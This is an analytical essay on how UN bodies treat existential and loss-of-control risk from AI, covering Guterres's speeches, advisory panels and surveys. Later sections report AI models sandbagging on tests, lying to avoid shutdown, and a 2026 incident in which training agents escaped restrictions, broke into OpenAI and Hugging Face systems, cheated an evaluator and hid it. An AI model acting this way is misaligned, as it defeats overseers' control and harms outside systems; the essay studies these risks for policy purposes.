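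Climate change is a harder case. In 2018 Guterres called it an existential threat to most life on the planet, and especially to humankind, so he has at times applied the word to the whole species. Very severe warming could cause famine and mass migration, but few scientists expect it to kill everyone. For a low-lying island state such as Tuvalu, though, the threat to the country's existence is literal. People often don't say whose existence they mean, and Guterres has some reason to leave it open because he represents both Tuvalu and the rest of humanity.

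The omission of nuclear weapons is odd. A large nuclear war could kill billions of people within a few years, through famine as well as explosions, and it might end civilisation even if some people survived. Nuclear war is therefore a better candidate for an existential catastrophe than inequality. Guterres has campaigned against nuclear weapons for years, so he is unlikely to think them a lesser problem. He was more likely naming the problems he most wanted leaders to discuss the following week than ranking dangers by their power to destroy humanity.

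His language also changed within a year. At a press conference in September 2025, he listed new technologies "racing ahead without guardrails" alongside wars, impunity, an overheating planet and widening inequalities (United Nations, *UN Secretary-General’s Press Conference*, 2025). In 2026 he called three items from much the same list existential threats. AI had advanced a great deal in those twelve months, which might justify the stronger term for AI, but it is hard to see what change in inequality would justify it.

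"Runaway" is also ambiguous. It can describe a machine that nobody can stop or an industry that is moving too fast, and Guterres had used it in the second sense in Geneva when he spoke of AI advancing at "runaway speed". The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti chose the first sense. Its report *Генсек ООН предупредил, чем может обернуться потеря контроля над ИИ* (2026) translates the phrase as AI that has got out of control, and the headline says Guterres warned of what a loss of control could lead to. The translation is reasonable, but it would lead a Russian official to think he had taken a clearer position on loss of control than his English words establish.

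In these speeches, "existential" mostly means "extremely serious". The secretary-general has described dangers that could be existential in the strict sense, especially nuclear war and an irreversible loss of control, but his use of the word is poor evidence that he had either in mind. Other UN officials also use it loosely. Farge reports in *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’* that Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, has warned that AI could pose an "existential risk". The risks Farge says his office listed included disruption to services, communications and democratic systems, which most countries would recover from.

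### What a speech can achieve

A secretary-general's speech is not binding, but it can bring a subject to the attention of people who can act on it. It can also help governments that already agree with it. For example, a minister who wants money for AI testing can point out that the head of the UN thinks the matter is urgent. The secretary-general can also add items to the General Assembly's provisional agenda and bring matters to the Security Council. He has hardly needed the second power for AI, because the United Kingdom called the Council's 2023 debate and South Korea called the one in 2025.

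Guterres has had the most success in getting new UN institutions created. In July 2023 he announced an advisory board on AI and welcomed calls for a new UN body partly modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The advisory board started work that year, and the General Assembly later created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. His speeches probably helped, but it is hard to say how much, because ChatGPT would have put AI on the UN's agenda under almost any secretary-general.

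He has had much less success in restraining powerful states. In July 2023 he called on states to agree by 2026 on a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. He repeated the demand in the Security Council in 2024 and 2025. In July 2026 he said in Geneva that states were still "at the discussion table" and urged them not to wait for an atrocity. A weapons ban would require more of governments than setting up a panel, because some of them would have to give up something they want.

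Shortly before Guterres's September press conference, Reuters reported that American and Chinese officials were planning talks on AI risks. This was very close to what he went on to request, but his words that day can't have caused the plan, because it came first. He recognises that his influence is limited. In an interview that month, he acknowledged that the Security Council was paralysed when it came to ending conflicts, according to the Associated Press' *Preparing to leave office, with world beset by problems, UN chief talks* (2026).

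### Too alarming or too weak?

The US government considers this kind of language harmful. At the Security Council in September 2025, its representative described "so-called 'existential risks'" as an ideological fixation and a danger to progress. He argued that broad regulation would stifle innovation and concentrate power, making it more likely that someone would use AI "for tyranny and conquest". A year later, two days before Guterres spoke of existential threats, President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a hoax and said the United States already had guardrails in place.

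The argument about tyranny deserves an answer, because a permanent tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe, and anyone who wanted to rule the world would want control of a UN agency with power over all advanced AI. But this is an objection to creating such an agency, and it does not show that the risk is imaginary. It also applies only weakly to what Guterres asked for in September 2026, since governments can exchange information and agree on a few limits without handing control to anyone.

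Another objection is that Guterres relies on the word of AI developers, who may exaggerate the power of their products. In 2024, a member of the OECD's Expert Group similarly suggested that large companies drive talk of AGI to help secure funding. That explanation had become less convincing by September 2026, because company leaders were calling for slower development, which investors don't usually reward. A slowdown could still benefit companies that are already ahead, but it is harder to find a commercial motive for a researcher who resigns.

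One can also criticize Guterres for saying too little. Maria Ressa, who chairs the Scientific Panel with Bengio, said in July 2026 that the risks to societies, security and the human species were already "too high". In UN News' *‘The science is here’*, Bengio warns that scientists cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or in the hands of malicious users. Guterres stood beside them at the launch and talked mostly about shared rules. Türk has called for "cast-iron guarantees" to make AI secure. If Bengio is right that nobody can give such guarantees, Türk's demand, taken literally, would prevent the release of the most advanced systems.

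The gap between Guterres's warnings and his requests was widest in September. He called runaway AI an existential threat, but in the requests Reuters reported, he asked for less than some of the AI companies' own leaders, who wanted development to slow down. The contacts between governments that he asked for seem a very modest response to such a threat. The best defence of Guterres is that modest steps were all he could hope to get. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their capitals in 1963 while they still disagreed about nearly everything, and it was useful because it did not depend on trust. If Guterres had publicly demanded a pause, Washington would certainly have rejected it, and he might have lost whatever influence he had there.

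His loose use of "existential" is harder to defend. Skeptics can point to inequality as proof that the word is rhetoric, and people who fear extinction lose the one word that set their concern apart from other serious problems.

### The OECD's secretary-general and the next head of the UN

Mathias Cormann, a former Australian finance minister who has led the OECD since 2021, is not known to have called AI an existential threat. This needn't mean he disagrees with Guterres. The OECD's secretary-general chairs the Council when the members' ambassadors meet and has to help them reach agreement, which a dramatic personal statement could make harder. The OECD also deals with economic policy, not defence, whereas Guterres raised AI most often as a matter of war and peace. Cormann's staff have been more willing to use the word "existential". The workshop that led to the Expert Group, held in his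 second year in office, was part of an OECD initiative with "existential risks" in its title.

Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and he has no successor whose opinions on AI anyone could compare with his. By 4 December the Security Council had still not recommended any of the eight candidates, according to AsiaOne's *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). In the tenth informal poll, on 30 November, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who heads the UN's trade and development body, had eleven votes in favour, two more than she needed, but two permanent members opposed her, according to leaked results in Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates and Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett of Guyana followed with eight each. The UN Charter does not lay down what happens if the Council cannot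 agree, as Massoud (2026) notes in *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres’s successor?*

The selection procedure may discourage candidates for secretary-general from using strong language about AI. The United States and China can each veto a candidate, and the US government has rejected both talk of existential risk and central control of AI by international bodies. Candidates therefore have good reason to say little about either subject before they are appointed.

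## Global risk: the UN's advisory bodies on AI

The board of experts that Guterres had announced in July 2023 began work that October as the High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body). Its members had to work out how the world should govern AI, and they based their case on the claim that AI's risks are global. A harm may be global because it reaches everyone, or because the people who suffer it had no say in the decisions that caused it. The Advisory Body relied on both senses of "global", although they call for different remedies.

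### Members, method and "majority consensus"

Guterres chose 39 members from 33 countries out of more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. They served in a personal capacity, so the American, Chinese and Russian members did not speak for their governments. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, who had led Spain's work on AI policy, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google. Two members, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who funds research on existential risk, and the Chinese AI scientist Zeng Yi, had signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Another member, Abeba Birhane, is known for her research on the harms of existing AI systems.

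The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI wrote its interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), in under two months. The report describes a "global governance deficit", in which a few companies in a few countries get most of the benefits of AI while the harms fall unevenly. It also lists seven functions that international institutions might perform. The mildest is to assess regularly where AI is heading, and the toughest include coordinating emergency responses and holding countries and companies to agreed rules.

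The members then consulted more than 2,000 people and received over 250 written submissions. They held expert discussions called "deep dives", including three on peace and security, two on agriculture and one with faith groups. None of the discussions was specifically about AGI or loss of control, though the one on open-source AI and the direction of the technology may have touched on them.

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 19 September 2024. According to a note at the front, the report represents "a majority consensus" and no member is expected to endorse every point. This is a weaker standard than consensus in the General Assembly, because members who disagreed could not block the text. The note also describes the agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous". The report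 does not record who disagreed or about what, so readers can't tell whether Tallinn wanted more about extinction or Birhane wanted less.

### Extinction in one sentence

The Advisory Body mentions extinction near the end of its report. Its members had spoken to people who expected AI to bring boundless benefits and to others who feared "division and unemployment, and even extinction". They did not know which future was more likely, so they focused on near-term opportunities and risks, "based on science and grounded in fact".

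It was reasonable to admit ignorance, but this doesn't justify focusing on the near term. If the members had no idea whether extinction was likely, they had no grounds for treating it as unlikely either. They also relied on a forecast in a passage on economics, where they report that experts expect generative AI to have transformative effects within the decade. In 2024, this was no more established than a forecast of disaster. A better reason is that they wanted proposals that governments could adopt within about a year, and governments were more likely to agree on present harms.

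They also accepted one of the main premises behind concern about loss of control, writing that nobody understands AI's inner workings well enough "to fully control its outputs or predict its evolution". They used this to argue for global governance but did not consider how badly things might go if the systems became much more capable.

The report's method of sorting risks makes extinction easy to overlook. It calls a complete list of AI risks "a fool's errand" and proposes starting instead from who is vulnerable, such as children, minorities or workers whose jobs AI could do. This works well for a biased hiring system, because it leads officials to the applicants who lose out. It doesn't help officials decide what to do about an AI system that could kill everyone, because everyone is vulnerable. The report's table of vulnerabilities covers individuals, politics and society, the economy and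 the environment, but has no entry for the survival of humanity.

### The AI Risk Global Pulse Check

The Advisory Body commissioned a survey of experts' fears about AI, called the AI Risk Global Pulse Check. The UN's technology office ran it from 13 to 25 May 2024 and received answers from 348 experts in 68 countries. The office invited people from its own and the Advisory Body's networks, then people those invitees recommended, so the sample was diverse but not random. Half the respondents were nationals of countries in the UN's Western group, which includes western Europe, the United States, Canada and Australia.

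The main question was how concerned respondents were that harms from AI would become "substantially more serious and/or widespread" in the next 18 months. They answered for AI in general and for 14 kinds of harm, on a scale from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned). Overall, 71% were concerned or very concerned. The table shows seven of the 14 harms.

| Harm | Concerned or very concerned | Average, Western group | Average, others |
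|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to information, such as disinformation | 78% | 4.28 | 4.13 |
| Use of AI in armed conflict by states | 75% | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Inequality from unequal control of AI | 74% | 4.06 | 4.14 |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and others | 72% | 4.00 | 4.05 |
| Harm to workers | 52% | 3.36 | 3.54 |
| Unintended autonomous actions, such as loss of control | 42% | 2.95 | 3.28 |
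| Unintended interactions among AI systems | 38% | 3.04 | 2.98 |

Loss of control ranked second to last among the experts' concerns. They worried most about harms that people cause on purpose or that powerful institutions allow, and least about the two kinds of harm that nobody intends.

The ranking is weak evidence about long-term risk, because the question covered only the year and a half to November 2025. Someone convinced that humans would lose control of AI in 2032 could truthfully have answered "not concerned". The category also included deceptive or manipulative actions by AI agents, so the 42% may include people who worried more about those than about loss of control. Even so, 42% is a lot for such a short period and a harm with hardly any track record.

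Survey respondents from outside the Western group were more worried about losing control of AI than Western respondents were. The difference was a third of a point, one of the largest gaps for any harm, and Western respondents ranked loss of control last of all 14 harms. These results are evidence against the claim, sometimes made by skeptics, that this fear is a preoccupation of rich Western countries.

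The UN published the full distribution of answers, which the OECD never did for its Expert Group's survey. For example, 14% of the experts were not concerned at all about unintended autonomous actions, and 16% were very concerned. The experts were therefore spread across the scale rather than split into two camps, at least over so short a period.

### Seven recommendations

The Advisory Body made seven recommendations:

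1. an international scientific panel on AI
2. a policy dialogue at the UN twice a year
3. an exchange for technical standards
4. a network of training centres
5. a global fund for AI
6. a framework for the data used to train AI
7. a small AI office in the UN Secretariat

The panel is the most relevant to long-term risk. It would publish an annual report on AI's capabilities and risks, and extra reports when new risks emerged. The dialogue would let governments tell one another about AI incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies. For instance, if an AI agent spread through one country's hospital computers, officials elsewhere could learn how it got in. The standards exchange would keep a register of ways to measure and evaluate AI systems, which inspectors would need if governments ever set binding limits. The AI office would support all this work, and the Advisory Body suggested it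 start by helping countries describe their risk thresholds and safety frameworks.

The training network, the fund and the data framework are mainly meant to spread the benefits of AI. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI estimated that building AI capacity in poorer countries would cost 350 million to 1 billion US dollars a year, less than 1% of what private investors had put into AI in 2023. Some of the money would pay for safety testing tools, but most would help people such as farmers who need advice in their own language. The spending would do little about the most powerful systems.

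None of the seven recommendations would give anyone the power to stop a dangerous project. Governments fairly quickly took up the two most relevant to long-term risk, the panel and the dialogue. The Global Digital Compact, which they adopted three days after the report came out, approved both in principle, and the General Assembly created them in August 2025. When the dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026, its agenda included severe risks. *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (Kawamori, 2026) describes the dialogue's central question as whether AI can benefit all of humanity safely, fairly and without catastrophic harm.

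### An atomic agency for AI?

Guterres had asked for more than this. The Advisory Body's terms of reference allowed it to recommend the functions, form and timetable of a new international agency for AI. The usual model for such an agency is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Countries that join the IAEA's system get help with nuclear power and medicine, and in return let inspectors check that they are not diverting material to weapons. The Security Council may act against a country that cheats. According to Glenn's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the world may need something similar for AI.

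The Advisory Body decided against recommending an agency for the time being. It concluded that the case for a body with powers to monitor, verify and enforce had not been made, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. Only the first reason concerns whether an agency would be useful, since governments could lack interest in one even if it were badly needed. Participants in the consultations also pointed out that a treaty would have to come first, to set the rules that inspectors would enforce.

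The report also explains why AI is harder to inspect than nuclear energy. Making a nuclear weapon requires particular materials, most of which governments control, and the work is expensive and hard to hide. AI has many uses, private companies build most of it, and someone could turn it into a weapon cheaply and in secret.

This is a good objection to policing all AI, but it is less convincing for the most advanced systems. Developers train those in huge data centres that use as much electricity as a city and would be hard to hide from inspectors. The Advisory Body acknowledges part of this in a footnote, which notes that any given AI system gets cheaper over time while the most advanced ones, "arguably the most important to control", get more expensive. An agency could therefore monitor the most advanced systems, but each new level of capability would become easy to hide within a few years.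 If better methods keep halving the computing power needed about every eight months, as they did until 2023, a system that takes 64,000 chips to train today would take 1,000 in four years.

The Advisory Body did describe what might justify reconsidering an agency:

- the prospect that someone will develop AI that people cannot control or contain
- the use of AI systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state
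- signs of "superintelligence", which it did not see in the AI of 2024

These thresholds are vague, and the Advisory Body named nobody to judge whether the world had crossed them. In 2024 some experts thought uncontrollable AI was already in prospect, while others think it never will be. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, has proposed more specific conditions for shutting a system down. According to Glenn, they are that the system can improve itself by rewriting its own code, set its own goals, acquire resources and act autonomously, all without human involvement. Testers could at least look for each ability separately.

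Timing is a bigger problem. The Advisory Body warned that waiting for a threat to emerge might mean responding too late. It proposed that the scientific panel keep watch, but governments would still need an institution that could deal with any danger the panel found. The report's example of chemical weapons is discouraging, because the first limits date from 1899 and governments did not conclude the Chemical Weapons Convention until 1993. Even if they moved ten times as fast on AI, they would need more than nine years.

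The political judgement, however, has held up well. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said that the United States "totally" rejected international bodies' attempts to assert centralised control over AI, according to the World Academy of Art and Science. Without the United States, an agency would be unable to inspect many of the leading developers.

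### The AGI report of 2025

On 28 May 2025, eight months after the Advisory Body's final report, a different panel published *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*. *AGI Governance and the United Nations* (Glenn, 2025) lists the panel's nine members. The chair was Jerome Glenn, head of the Millennium Project, a non-profit that studies the future. Members included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, the Chinese public policy scholar Lan Xue, and Tallinn, who had also served on the Advisory Body.

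This panel was far more alarmed, warning in its report that AGI could emerge within the decade and could bring loss of control and existential threats, according to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025). Glenn's 2026 slides reproduce the report's list of risks, which includes weapons of mass destruction, attacks on infrastructure and extreme concentration of power. One listed risk is existential in the strict sense, because AGI could become uncontrollable and reliable human oversight might be impossible to restore.

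Unlike the Advisory Body, the panel cited specific evidence. Researchers had documented deceptive strategies in several leading models, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. AI systems can therefore mislead people in tests, which would make a loss of control harder to detect, but this evidence doesn't show that they could escape control outside a test. That would depend on how capable and independent future systems become.

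The panel asked the General Assembly to hold a special session on AGI to consider an early-warning observatory, a system for certifying that AGI is safe, a framework convention and a feasibility study for a UN agency. Certification or a convention would go well beyond anything in the Advisory Body's report. But the two groups were closer on the agency than they sound, since even this panel asked only for a study and considered AGI much harder to manage than nuclear energy.

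The panel that gave the warning worked for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a group of former Assembly presidents that dates from 1992. Many readers probably thought the warning came from the UN itself. NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action*, for example, attributed it to "the United Nations". The former presidents can only give advice, so *Governance of the transition to AGI*, on the blog dw2 (2025), is too generous in comparing the Council to Britain's House of Lords, which can amend and delay laws. When the former presidents agreed on a declaration in April 2025, a Slovak diplomat had to ask the secretary-general to circulate it as an Assembly document, as the covering letter to UNCPGA's *Bratislava Declaration of the Council of Presidents* (2025) shows.

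The panel submitted its report to the Assembly's president. The report has less official standing than the Advisory Body's, which came from a group that the secretary-general had set up. The panel's agreement on AGI, like that of the OECD's 2022 workshop, may also partly reflect who was invited. Tallinn sat on both the panel and the Advisory Body, yet their reports differ greatly on extinction, so a group's other members and its assignment evidently have a large effect on what it reports.

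The panel's requests had little effect. The former presidents discussed the report, UN reform and the choice of the next secretary-general at a dinner for the Assembly's new president, Annalena Baerbock. By March 2026, the Club of Rome, a think tank best known for its 1972 warning about the limits to growth, had taken up the cause. Its *Open letter to the President of the UN General Assembly* calls for a special session and for the report's "immediate distribution" to member states, which suggests that they had not officially received it. Glenn also signed the letter. In May 2026 he was still listing the special session among points for discussion, and the Assembly is not known to have called one since.

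The Advisory Body's cautious approach did more to create institutions than the AGI panel's urgent one. But governments may have accepted a scientific panel and a dialogue because neither restrains anyone.

### The ITU's two routes to catastrophe

The ITU returned to existential risk in its September 2025 governance report, which it offered as input to the UN dialogue, but it did not take a side. The report compared forecasts of when AGI might arrive. Some Google executives expected it by about 2030, while nearly 3,000 researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047. The report also cited an Apple study in which AI models that reason step by step failed as puzzles became more complex. That study tested models from early 2025 or before, so it is weak evidence about those of late 2026.

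The ITU distinguished two ways in which AI might cause an existential catastrophe. In the "decisive" version, a single abrupt event causes it, such as the arrival of a superintelligence that nobody can control. In the "accumulative" version, many smaller disruptions weaken society until it collapses permanently, though a healthy country could recover from any one of them. For example, faked recordings might discredit an election, automated trading might then set off a banking crisis, and a cyberattack might cut off electricity while the disputed government struggled to respond.

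If the accumulative version is right, the Advisory Body was doing more about existential risk than it claimed, because disinformation, conflict and inequality would all contribute to that risk. But this version is hard to test. Societies have recovered from wars, famines and plagues, often several at once, so its supporters need to explain why AI would make a collapse permanent. Otherwise, almost any social problem could count as existential.

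The ITU also described an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may waste money on a danger that never appears, while those that wait for proof may act too late. It suggested that developers be required to present a "safety case", an evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable. This would put the burden of proof on the developer instead of the regulator. But the ITU recognised that a system may appear safe in tests and behave differently elsewhere.

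### Global in reach and global in voice

A case can fit one of the Advisory Body's two ideas of global risk but not the other. Suppose a bank in Malawi buys American software that wrongly refuses loans to farmers. The farmers had no say in how the company designed it, but the harm is local, and Malawi's government could ban the software immediately. If all 193 members of the UN instead voted to allow an experiment with a very powerful AI system, and it escaped and killed everyone, the harm would be global even though every government had a say.

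The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI had strong evidence that many countries lack a say in how AI is governed. It examined seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD AI Principles, and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 to none. Those 118 included 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group and none of the 29 in its Western group. The body argued that if a few developers and their home countries make the decisions, they will impose the effects of AI on most people "without their having any say".

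The Advisory Body applied this point about unfairness mostly to unequal access and influence, but extinction would be the most extreme example. A company in California or Hangzhou could risk the lives of eight billion people, nearly all of whom had never agreed to it. The Advisory Body could have made this argument without deciding how likely extinction was, since people usually object to others risking their lives even when the chance of death is small.

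The remedies can also conflict, as they did in 2026 when Guterres moved from seeking a universal approach to seeking guardrails among the leading AI countries. The Advisory Body argued that rules must cover the whole world to work, because developers could otherwise move to countries without them. This argument is convincing for AI that many people can build, but less so for the most advanced systems, which only a few companies can afford for now. As each of those systems becomes cheaper, the argument will apply to it too.

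Giving more countries a say might also change which risks the UN takes seriously. In the Pulse Check, respondents from outside the Western group were more worried about losing control of AI than those in it. One survey with a short time horizon doesn't show that their governments agree, but it is reason to doubt that a more representative UN would focus only on present harms.

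## Loss of control: the UN Scientific Panel on AI

The Scientific Panel, which the Advisory Body proposed in 2024, has paid far more attention to loss of control than the Advisory Body did. The panel's members discussed the subject in their first report, in July 2026, and in September they defined the term and applied it to a real incident. They do not represent governments, but the General Assembly created the panel and appointed them, which gives their findings more standing than those of most experts who warn about AI.

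### Forty experts and no recommendations

The UN General Assembly established the panel on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*. The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, according to Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution count*.

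The panel's members gather and weigh existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. They publish an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and shorter briefs when they see a need. They can therefore tell governments that companies' safety tests are unreliable, but cannot recommend banning a system that fails one.

The resolution also limits the panel to non-military AI. Guterres had warned the Security Council that an algorithm might decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but the panel is not allowed to study that danger. It also could not investigate an AI agent that escaped from an army's computers, though it could investigate one that escaped from a hospital's and did the same damage.

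Guterres nominated the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by the ITU, the UN's digital office and UNESCO, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. Their terms run from February 2026 to February 2029, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States.

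No government asked for a vote when the UN General Assembly created the panel. At the same meeting, the United States showed it was willing to stand alone by casting the only vote against a text on co-operation with a group of former Soviet republics, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. It objected to the panel later, when the Assembly appointed the members. The American representative refused to cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and criticised "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the experts.

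The first objection hardly applies to the panel, which has no authority over AI. The second is more serious, because the UN picked only about one candidate in 65, and other members might have written a different report.

In November 2026, a General Assembly committee approved a draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russia had proposed the draft to support the work of the panel and the UN's dialogue on AI, the Russian legal news agency RAPSI reported. The United States and the European Union objected to it. The dispute was about the UN's wider role in discussions of AI, so governments that voted no do not necessarily want to close the panel.

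### The preliminary report of July 2026

The members first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, in time for the Global Dialogue in Geneva. According to Ressa, they wrote it in about a month and a half.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that AI was progressing very fast. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On a test of doctoral-level scientific reasoning, the best models' scores rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%. The panel also reproduced an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that combines about 40 tests into one index. The best score on that index rose by 8.1 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.3 points a year afterwards.

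The members were much less impressed by the methods for checking whether AI systems are safe. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own products and decide which results to share with governments, so assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Some models can also detect testing and may then perform worse on purpose. If a model does badly on a test of whether it can help make a poison, for example, officials may not know whether it lacks the knowledge or is withholding it.

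The report defines deception as an AI system systematically misleading people or other AI agents about its knowledge, plans or capabilities. The members wrote that this is "increasingly observed in practice", and that models have lied and cheated to avoid being shut down. Their source for the second claim is a 2024 survey of research, which is older than most of the agents the report covers. The 2025 AGI panel had already cited newer evidence, so the members probably used the older source because they had little time.

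The panel's report is also inconsistent about how far methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems have progressed. The executive summary says that reliable methods "are lacking", while a later chapter, citing a 2015 paper, says that such methods "remain underdeveloped". The second wording suggests that some methods already exist, so a government might respond to it differently.

The panel's strongest warning is that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Its first example is novices using AI for malicious purposes such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and its second is the difficulty of controlling autonomous systems. The members gave no probability for a catastrophe and did not mention human extinction.

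### How the members recorded disagreement

The panel is supposed to document where scientists disagree as well as where they agree. It did this well for economics. The report sets out forecasts that range from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a scenario in which output rises tenfold while wages fall sharply. It also explains that respondents to one large survey disagreed mainly because they had different expectations of how labour markets would absorb AI.

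The report contains nothing comparable on loss of control. The members listed seven areas where they could not yet draw confident conclusions, including jobs, the environment and the use of AI to make biological weapons, but not loss of control. They called the list a set of examples, so the omission may be accidental. Still, ministers reading the report would not learn that some experts consider a serious loss of control implausible.

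The report also doesn't show where the members disagreed among themselves. According to a note at the front, it represents "a broad consensus" and no member has to endorse every point. The agreement is "broad, but not unilateral", the same odd phrase the Advisory Body used in 2024. The wording, including the mistake, was apparently copied from the older note.

### What the co-chairs and the press added

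Ressa told reporters on 1 July that they were receiving "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", according to the United Nations transcript. She argued that 40 people who have to agree will drop the most alarming claims, and called the report "the minimum we all agree on". That is hard to reconcile with the note at the front, because if members need not endorse every point, some sentences may go beyond what all of them accept. A group that has to agree may also drop the most reassuring claims, so its compromise could overstate the risk as easily as understate it.

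Journalists made further changes. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reported a warning that there is no scientific guarantee that AI will remain under human control. The report states that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents "will not violate instructions". An agent that violates an instruction may still be under human control, just as a company can usually still dismiss an employee who ignores one. Rudaw quoted the report's sentence further down in its article.

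The table compares the report with others' interpretations of it. Two of the co-chairs' statements come from a press release by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026).

| Subject | The report's text | What someone else said |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | Progress is "potentially accelerating" | Ressa: "It is accelerating" |
| Control | No guarantee that agents will follow instructions | Rudaw: no guarantee that AI will stay under human control |
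| Catastrophe | Poor risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" | Bengio: science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm |
| Humanity | No mention of extinction | Ressa: the risks "to our species" are too high |
| Self-improving AI | The field is advancing "ultimately" towards it | Bengio: one plausible scenario among several |

Most of the changes made the message more alarming. eWeek's headline, *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*, for instance, attributes a phrase of Bengio's to the scientists in general. The last row of the table is an exception, because there the report makes a stronger claim than its co-chair did. Bengio told reporters that some researchers think AI has reached a plateau. He saw no evidence for this, but said companies could "hit a wall" the following month. He regarded AI that designs ever better versions of itself as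 a possibility governments should prepare for, whereas the report's summary of the science presents it as where the field is heading.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and evaluating on cybersecurity tasks got past their restrictions and broke into parts of both OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. The panel published its first brief, on this incident, in an unedited version on 21 September, while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly.

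The brief defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). In that press release, Bengio names three conditions that could together lead to it: "a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it". He says all three came together that summer "in a real system, not a laboratory". The agents were in fact taking part in training and tests, but the systems they broke into were real.

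Removing any one of these conditions should make a loss of control much less likely. A chatbot that can barely write a working program could do little harm even if it had a terrible goal. A highly capable agent with the same goal could also do little harm if it ran on a computer with no connection to anything else. Developers are unlikely to remove the second condition, capability, because that is what they sell. The remaining options are better training, to give agents the right goals, and better security around them.

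The panel's "default interpretation" was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. Its more serious concern was that training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Companies can fix poor security with methods they already know, but if training is also a cause, better security will help only until agents are clever enough to plan around it.

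The agents' goal was misaligned even though OpenAI was testing their ability to break into computers, because they broke into computers outside the test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* classifies this as goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal in training that leads to unintended behaviour in a new situation. This can happen without the agent having a goal of gaining power or avoiding shutdown.

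The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* reports that the agents also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. This behavior is harder to attribute to excessive zeal, but it may still have a simple explanation, because an agent that is rewarded whenever its cheating goes unnoticed will learn to cheat without being caught.

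### What the incident does not show

The incident shows that AI agents can do these things outside a laboratory exercise, but not how often they will or that a more capable agent would escape for good. The panel did not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat this uncertainty as reassuring and noted that stopping these agents does not prove that people could stop more capable ones.

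The missing figures include the number of evaluations that passed without trouble. One breach in a thousand tests would be a reason to stop testing until security improved, while one in ten million might call for only modest changes. The panel also pointed out that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. Minor losses of control are less speculative than they were in 2025, because there is now an early record of them, but a permanent loss of control remains as speculative as before.

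The evidence about the incident also has gaps. The panel relied on disclosures by the two companies, a review by METR and wider research. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, METR's brief review was meant to answer specific questions rather than look for the root cause. OpenAI therefore supplied much of the account of its own failure. It had reason to play down its carelessness and possibly to play up the power of its agents.

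Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* is more sceptical. Recorded Future, a security company, published the article in a series meant to separate AI hype from reality. It thinks the incident should put security managers on alert, but not for the reasons OpenAI gave. The panel's immediate lesson was also about ordinary security, so the two views are closer than they sound. They differ over whether something more worrying lies behind the incident, and a review that did not look for the root cause can't settle that.

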